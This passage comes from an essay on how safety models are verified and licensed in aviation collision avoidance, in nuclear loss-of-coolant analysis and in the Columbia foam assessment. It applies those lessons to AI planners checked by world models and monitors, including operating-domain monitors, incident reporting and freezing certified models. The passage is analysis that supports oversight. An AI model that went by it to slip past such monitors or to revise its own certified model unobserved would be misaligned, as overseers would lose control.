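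*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reported the first full results. With a three-second delay, about 15 billion states, or 2.3 percent, were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advice failed the check but some other advice would have passed. The other 97.7 percent included states in which no advice would pass, so not all of them were safe. For the later paper, the team applied this check only to the 196 billion states in which the pilot has no advice yet. About 15 billion of those, nearly 8 percent, were counterexamples, and in another 10 to 13 billion no advice would pass. These percentages are shares of table entries, not flights, and many of the states may almost never occur.

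Many of the counterexamples were also false alarms, because the first proof assumed that the pilot would follow the initial advice forever, whereas ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. The team therefore proved a second theorem that allows one later correction. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot responds.

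Some were real faults. In one state, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet a second, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet a second, and the other is 600 feet higher and descending at 25. In 20 seconds the other aircraft will be only 100 feet above the pilot's starting altitude. If the pilot keeps climbing, the pilot's aircraft will gain 660 feet and pass 560 feet above the other. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off after gaining about 68 feet and passes about 32 feet below the other aircraft. The advice was the best option in the optimizer's model, but it created a danger that had not existed. In a similar case in the 2015 paper, engineers traced the fault mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and began to improve it.

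Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. It covers only the table's grid points, but ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. It also leaves out turns, sensor errors and any collision-avoidance system on the other aircraft. The two models are less independent than they look, because the figures for pilot response came from research by ACAS X's designers. An error in those figures could make both models wrong about pilots without showing up in the comparison.

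Later work removed some of these limits. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lets the other aircraft act independently, including in confused ways that make a collision more likely. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates the step from a flight path to a safe region. But *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof, still lists assumptions about the pilot, including reaction time.

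### Simulation, flight tests and a collision below the limit

The designers had found the do-not-climb fault independently, by simulation. Simulations can include noisy sensors and pilots who ignore advice, but they cover only the encounters that somebody generates. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety over TCAS by 16 to 24 percent when pilots followed the advice and by about 47 percent when one of them did not. TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system.

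The engineers built their encounter generator from 12 million hours of radar records and simulated about 2,500 hours for each hour recorded. Running more simulations makes the results more precise, but it can't add kinds of encounters that are missing from the records. The report doesn't model future traffic, so it recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in service. It also recommends monitoring because engineers had tested the part that tracks other aircraft on only tens of thousands of flight hours, and two tracking bugs had recently turned up in TCAS equipment despite careful checks. Those bugs took more than a year to find and fix.

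Flight tests are far fewer. In 2013 the FAA flew a prototype in more than 120 encounter scenarios, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015). Even 120 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 40, so the flights were too few to measure rare failures. They tested whether the software worked on real hardware and whether pilots found the advice acceptable, which nobody could learn from the table or the proof.

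ACAS X does not have a long service record, but TCAS does, and it includes a January 2025 accident outside TCAS's operating domain. An airliner and an Army helicopter collided at low altitude near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found that the airliner's TCAS had worked as designed. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* explains that below certain altitudes TCAS does not issue instructions to climb or descend, so the crew never got one.

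According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, investigators concluded that ACAS Xa and its counterpart for helicopters could have significantly reduced the risk. But ACAS Xa also has altitude limits, because an instruction to descend is dangerous near the ground. The NTSB wants the limits lowered, and has objected that proposed legislation would only require the FAA to study whether that is feasible. The limits kept the system from giving advice that its designers could not justify, but left pilots in that airspace to rely on controllers and what they could see.

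### Two ways to license a reactor model

A large water-cooled reactor can lose most of its water within seconds if a main pipe breaks. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first with about 6 percent of the reactor's full power. Emergency pumps must refill the reactor before the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, gets too hot. Hot cladding reacts with steam, and the reaction makes the cladding brittle and releases more heat.

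Regulators can't break the main pipe of a working nuclear power station as a test, so they have to rely on a computer model. Around 1970, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small mock-up, and most of the water escaped through the break without reaching the core. Public hearings followed, with more than 22,000 pages of transcript. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission issued a rule, 10 CFR 50.46, that limits the calculated temperature of the fuel cladding to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Appendix K set out how to calculate it.

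Appendix K required engineers to use a deliberately pessimistic model. They had to assume that the reactor was running 2 percent above its licensed power and that decay heat was 20 percent higher than the standard of the time gave. They also had to assume the most damaging single failure in the emergency equipment and treat any emergency water that arrived while the reactor was still emptying as lost. These assumptions were meant to outweigh the model's other errors. A sound over-approximation has the same aim, but nobody had proved that these assumptions covered everything a reactor could do, and no theorem justified them like the one that lets designers use false stresses in a steel beam.

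Experiments later suggested that the margins were large. The most realistic took place in a small working reactor at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho. In a 1979 test, the cladding peaked at about 1,190°F. The coolant pumps had kept running and pushed water through the core early on, an effect that Appendix K excluded. In a similar test in 1982, the pumps slowed down too quickly to provide this early cooling, and the cladding reached about 1,480°F. Both results are far below 2,200°F, but the difference of nearly 300 degrees shows that it was right to exclude the early cooling. The test core was less than half as tall as a commercial one, so engineers still needed a model to apply the results to a power station.

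Other measurements reduced the uncertainty in decay heat to a few percent, which made an extra 20 percent hard to justify on physical grounds. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, began allowing companies to use a realistic model if they also calculated the uncertainty in the result and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. NRC guidance accepted 95 percent as high enough. Companies could still use Appendix K instead.

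More realistic models were also commercially attractive. If such a model lowers a plant's calculated temperature by 300 degrees, the plant has room to run at higher power, and some companies used that room to increase output. Doing so shrinks the physical margin, as it could on an electricity grid.

### Fifty-nine runs

A realistic accident model has dozens of uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat, the size of the break and how well steam cools the fuel. Engineers can't try every combination, so many use a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They run the model 59 times, each time drawing every input at random from its range of plausible values, and report the highest temperature.

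Let T be the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. One random run stays below T with probability 0.95. All 59 do so with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent. The chance that at least one run reaches T is therefore

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.952,

which is just over 95 percent. With 58 runs it would be just under. If the highest of the 59 temperatures is 1,900°F, engineers can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of possible runs would stay below 1,900. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, which is what makes the method affordable. (The arithmetic is the same as in the 3/n rule for systems that have not failed.) When engineers want joint limits on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, a common version of the method takes 124 runs.

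A company could cheat, even unintentionally, by doing the 59 runs ten times with different random numbers and reporting the lowest of the ten maximums. The chance that the reported figure was below T would then rise from 4.8 to 39 percent. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, and regulators have to fix the procedure in advance to prevent it.

Repeating the runs also can't reveal an error that all of them share. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages in the reactor, and in 2009 and 2011 the NRC warned that some approved models, including realistic ones, had not properly allowed for this. Their simulated accidents started with fuel that was too cool, so the highest of the 59 temperatures could be too low even if engineers had chosen the ranges carefully.

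The rule requires companies to report errors they discover in their models to the NRC, within 30 days if the errors change the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F. The sizes of separate errors are added together regardless of direction, so an error of 30°F upwards and one of 30°F downwards count as 60°F. A company may therefore have to report an error that made its model overestimate the temperature, even if there has been no incident at the plant.

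### Caution that points the wrong way

After a pipe breaks, steam fills the building around the reactor. To check whether the building will hold, engineers should assume a high pressure. But high pressure helps cool the core, because denser steam leaves the core more easily and lets water rise faster. Appendix K therefore requires a low pressure estimate for the cooling calculation. As with the reservoir's inflow, no single estimate is conservative for both dangers, so engineers do two calculations.

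A cautious assumption about one danger can make another worse, and this is harder to notice when different departments handle the two. The pessimistic model of a large pipe break required emergency diesel generators to deliver power within about ten seconds. To show that they could, plants repeatedly started them from cold at full speed, which wore out equipment the plants would need in any power cut. By 1984 the NRC was asking for fewer of these tests to make the generators more reliable.

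Regulators had also treated the largest pipe break as the most severe test. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, which had the effect of a small break. The reactor lost water over hours instead of seconds, which gave the operators time to intervene. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators saw a high water level in a tank connected to the reactor, concluded that there was too much water, and turned the pumps down. About half of the core melted. The plant had strong pumps because it was designed for the largest break, but the calculations did not account for operators turning them down.

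Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made much the same mistake eighteen months earlier, at low power and without serious damage. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about the mistake, but their warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

### Foam outside the test data

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers had to judge the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. For the wing's heat-resistant tiles they used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris would penetrate. Crater was based on tests with pieces of about 3 cubic inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large.

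In Crater, damage depth is proportional to the width of the debris if its shape, material and speed stay the same. A piece with 400 times the volume is about 7.4 times as wide, so Crater predicts damage about 7.4 times as deep. The tests included no debris of that size, so they could not show whether foam behaves this way.

Crater predicted that the foam would go through the entire tile. The engineers discounted this, partly because the formula had overestimated damage in tests and was therefore considered conservative, and partly because it did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But the tests had shown it to be conservative only for small pieces. A slide for managers mentioned near the bottom that the case was "significantly outside of test database".

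The engineers had a different model for the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon. This model was fitted to tests with ice, and it predicted a hole if the impact angle was more than 15 degrees. One of their estimates of the angle was 21 degrees, but they judged that the edge would hold because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them wanted photographs of the wing from orbit, but managers cancelled the request. On February 1 Columbia broke up as it returned through the atmosphere, and all seven crew members died. That July, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a panel from the front edge and made a hole about 16 inches across.

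This doesn't show that Crater was right, because its alarming result was about the tiles, and the fatal hole was almost certainly in the front edge, which it did not cover. The formula was used so far outside its data that its result was poor evidence of either danger or safety. The engineers could have concluded that they did not know whether the shuttle was safe, which was a good reason to take the photographs.

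The flight record available to them was also misleading. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights. The shuttle's requirements allowed no debris to hit it, but after each safe landing managers found it easier to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. Six safe landings after foam loss are compatible with a high chance of disaster on the seventh such flight, especially when the pieces differ in size and in where they hit.

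### What surrounded the models

Much of the difference between the model that failed at NASA and the ones that worked was in the institutions around them. The NASA model was not obviously cruder, since TCAS extrapolates in straight lines and Appendix K used a decay heat figure known to be too high. The AI proposals are uneven in how they address such institutions.

| Practice | Aviation | Reactors | Planning by AI |
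| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stated operating domain | TCAS gives no climb or descend instructions near the ground | Approval covers named types of plant and accident | Part of the proposals, with monitors to enforce it |
| Data from outside the model | Radar records and flight tests | Test reactors and mock-ups | Good for grids, poor for people |
| Reports of small errors | Near misses and alerts | Model errors above 50°F | No equivalent for world models |
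| Slow change | Years of trials before a new standard | Fourteen years before the realistic route | Models that AI systems may rewrite within hours |

At least on paper, AI planning is strongest at handling operating domains, the conditions under which a model holds. NASA's analysts knew that the formula had been tested only on small pieces, but nothing stopped them from using it outside that range. The monitor and backup proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues would activate when a system left its operating domain, but only if sensors could measure the relevant quantities. Nobody has a comparable way to detect when a conversation has left the operating domain of a model of the listener.

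Independent data exist for some of the proposed applications. Grid operators have long records of demand and faults, and could give part of them to people who did not help build the model. The ACAS X work also suggests adding a step to the gatekeeper workflow, in which a second team writes a different model and searches for plans that pass in one model and fail in the other. The ACAS X teams shared assumptions about people, but the search would find the most if the teams did not.

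Incident reporting is the weakest point. In aviation it covers events in which nobody was hurt. NASA has run a confidential system for such reports since 1976, and researchers collect the alerts that TCAS units transmit to the ground. A report for the FAA describes how one company passed on its observations from tests of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, to the committees that write the standards. Where reporting is missing, dangers build up unnoticed. The NTSB found that the Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not recognize that their helicopters were repeatedly flying too high and too close to other aircraft.

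Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents. This is a start, but it is closer to reporting crashes than to reporting that a model is off by 50 degrees. A rule like the nuclear one would require a company to tell a regulator whenever something happened that a certified world model had ruled out, even if the plan had enough margin to handle it.

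Somebody independent also has to read the reports and be free to criticize the regulator. The NTSB can do that, although it can't compel anyone to act. It made 33 recommendations after the Washington collision, and in September it called the FAA's responses to 11 of them unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). One was about requiring aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. AI has no investigator of similar standing.

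Slow change is the hardest of these practices to copy. The prototype of ACAS X flew in 2013. Work on a European rule for it began in 2019, and EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2023) still put its adoption in 2024. The drawback of such delays is that people keep flying with the older system. But a slow schedule gives people time to find errors while few aircraft depend on the new design, and it leaves the design unchanged long enough for experience with it to remain relevant. If an AI system revises its world model every day, each revision makes most of that experience irrelevant. Companies could freeze the certified model for a year at a time and let the AI improve a copy that controls nothing.

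None of these practices produced the safety record alone. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) calculates that by 2007 there was about one mid-air collision in every 100 million hours of jet flight, a tenth of the rate in 1970. Controllers, radar and altitude rules prevent most conflicts before TCAS has to act, so a rare error in its model leads to a collision only if those protections have also failed. The AI proposals sometimes rely much more on the model, because the system may not act without the proof.

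ACAS X also has very little freedom. It chooses among 18 messages, all about vertical speed, and a pilot decides whether to obey. These limits are a large part of why a computer could check the advice in every state of the table. A planner that can compose its own sequences of actions has far more ways to run into an error in its model, and nobody can check them all in eight days. Operators who want evidence as good as aviation's may have to give their AI a similarly short list of actions.
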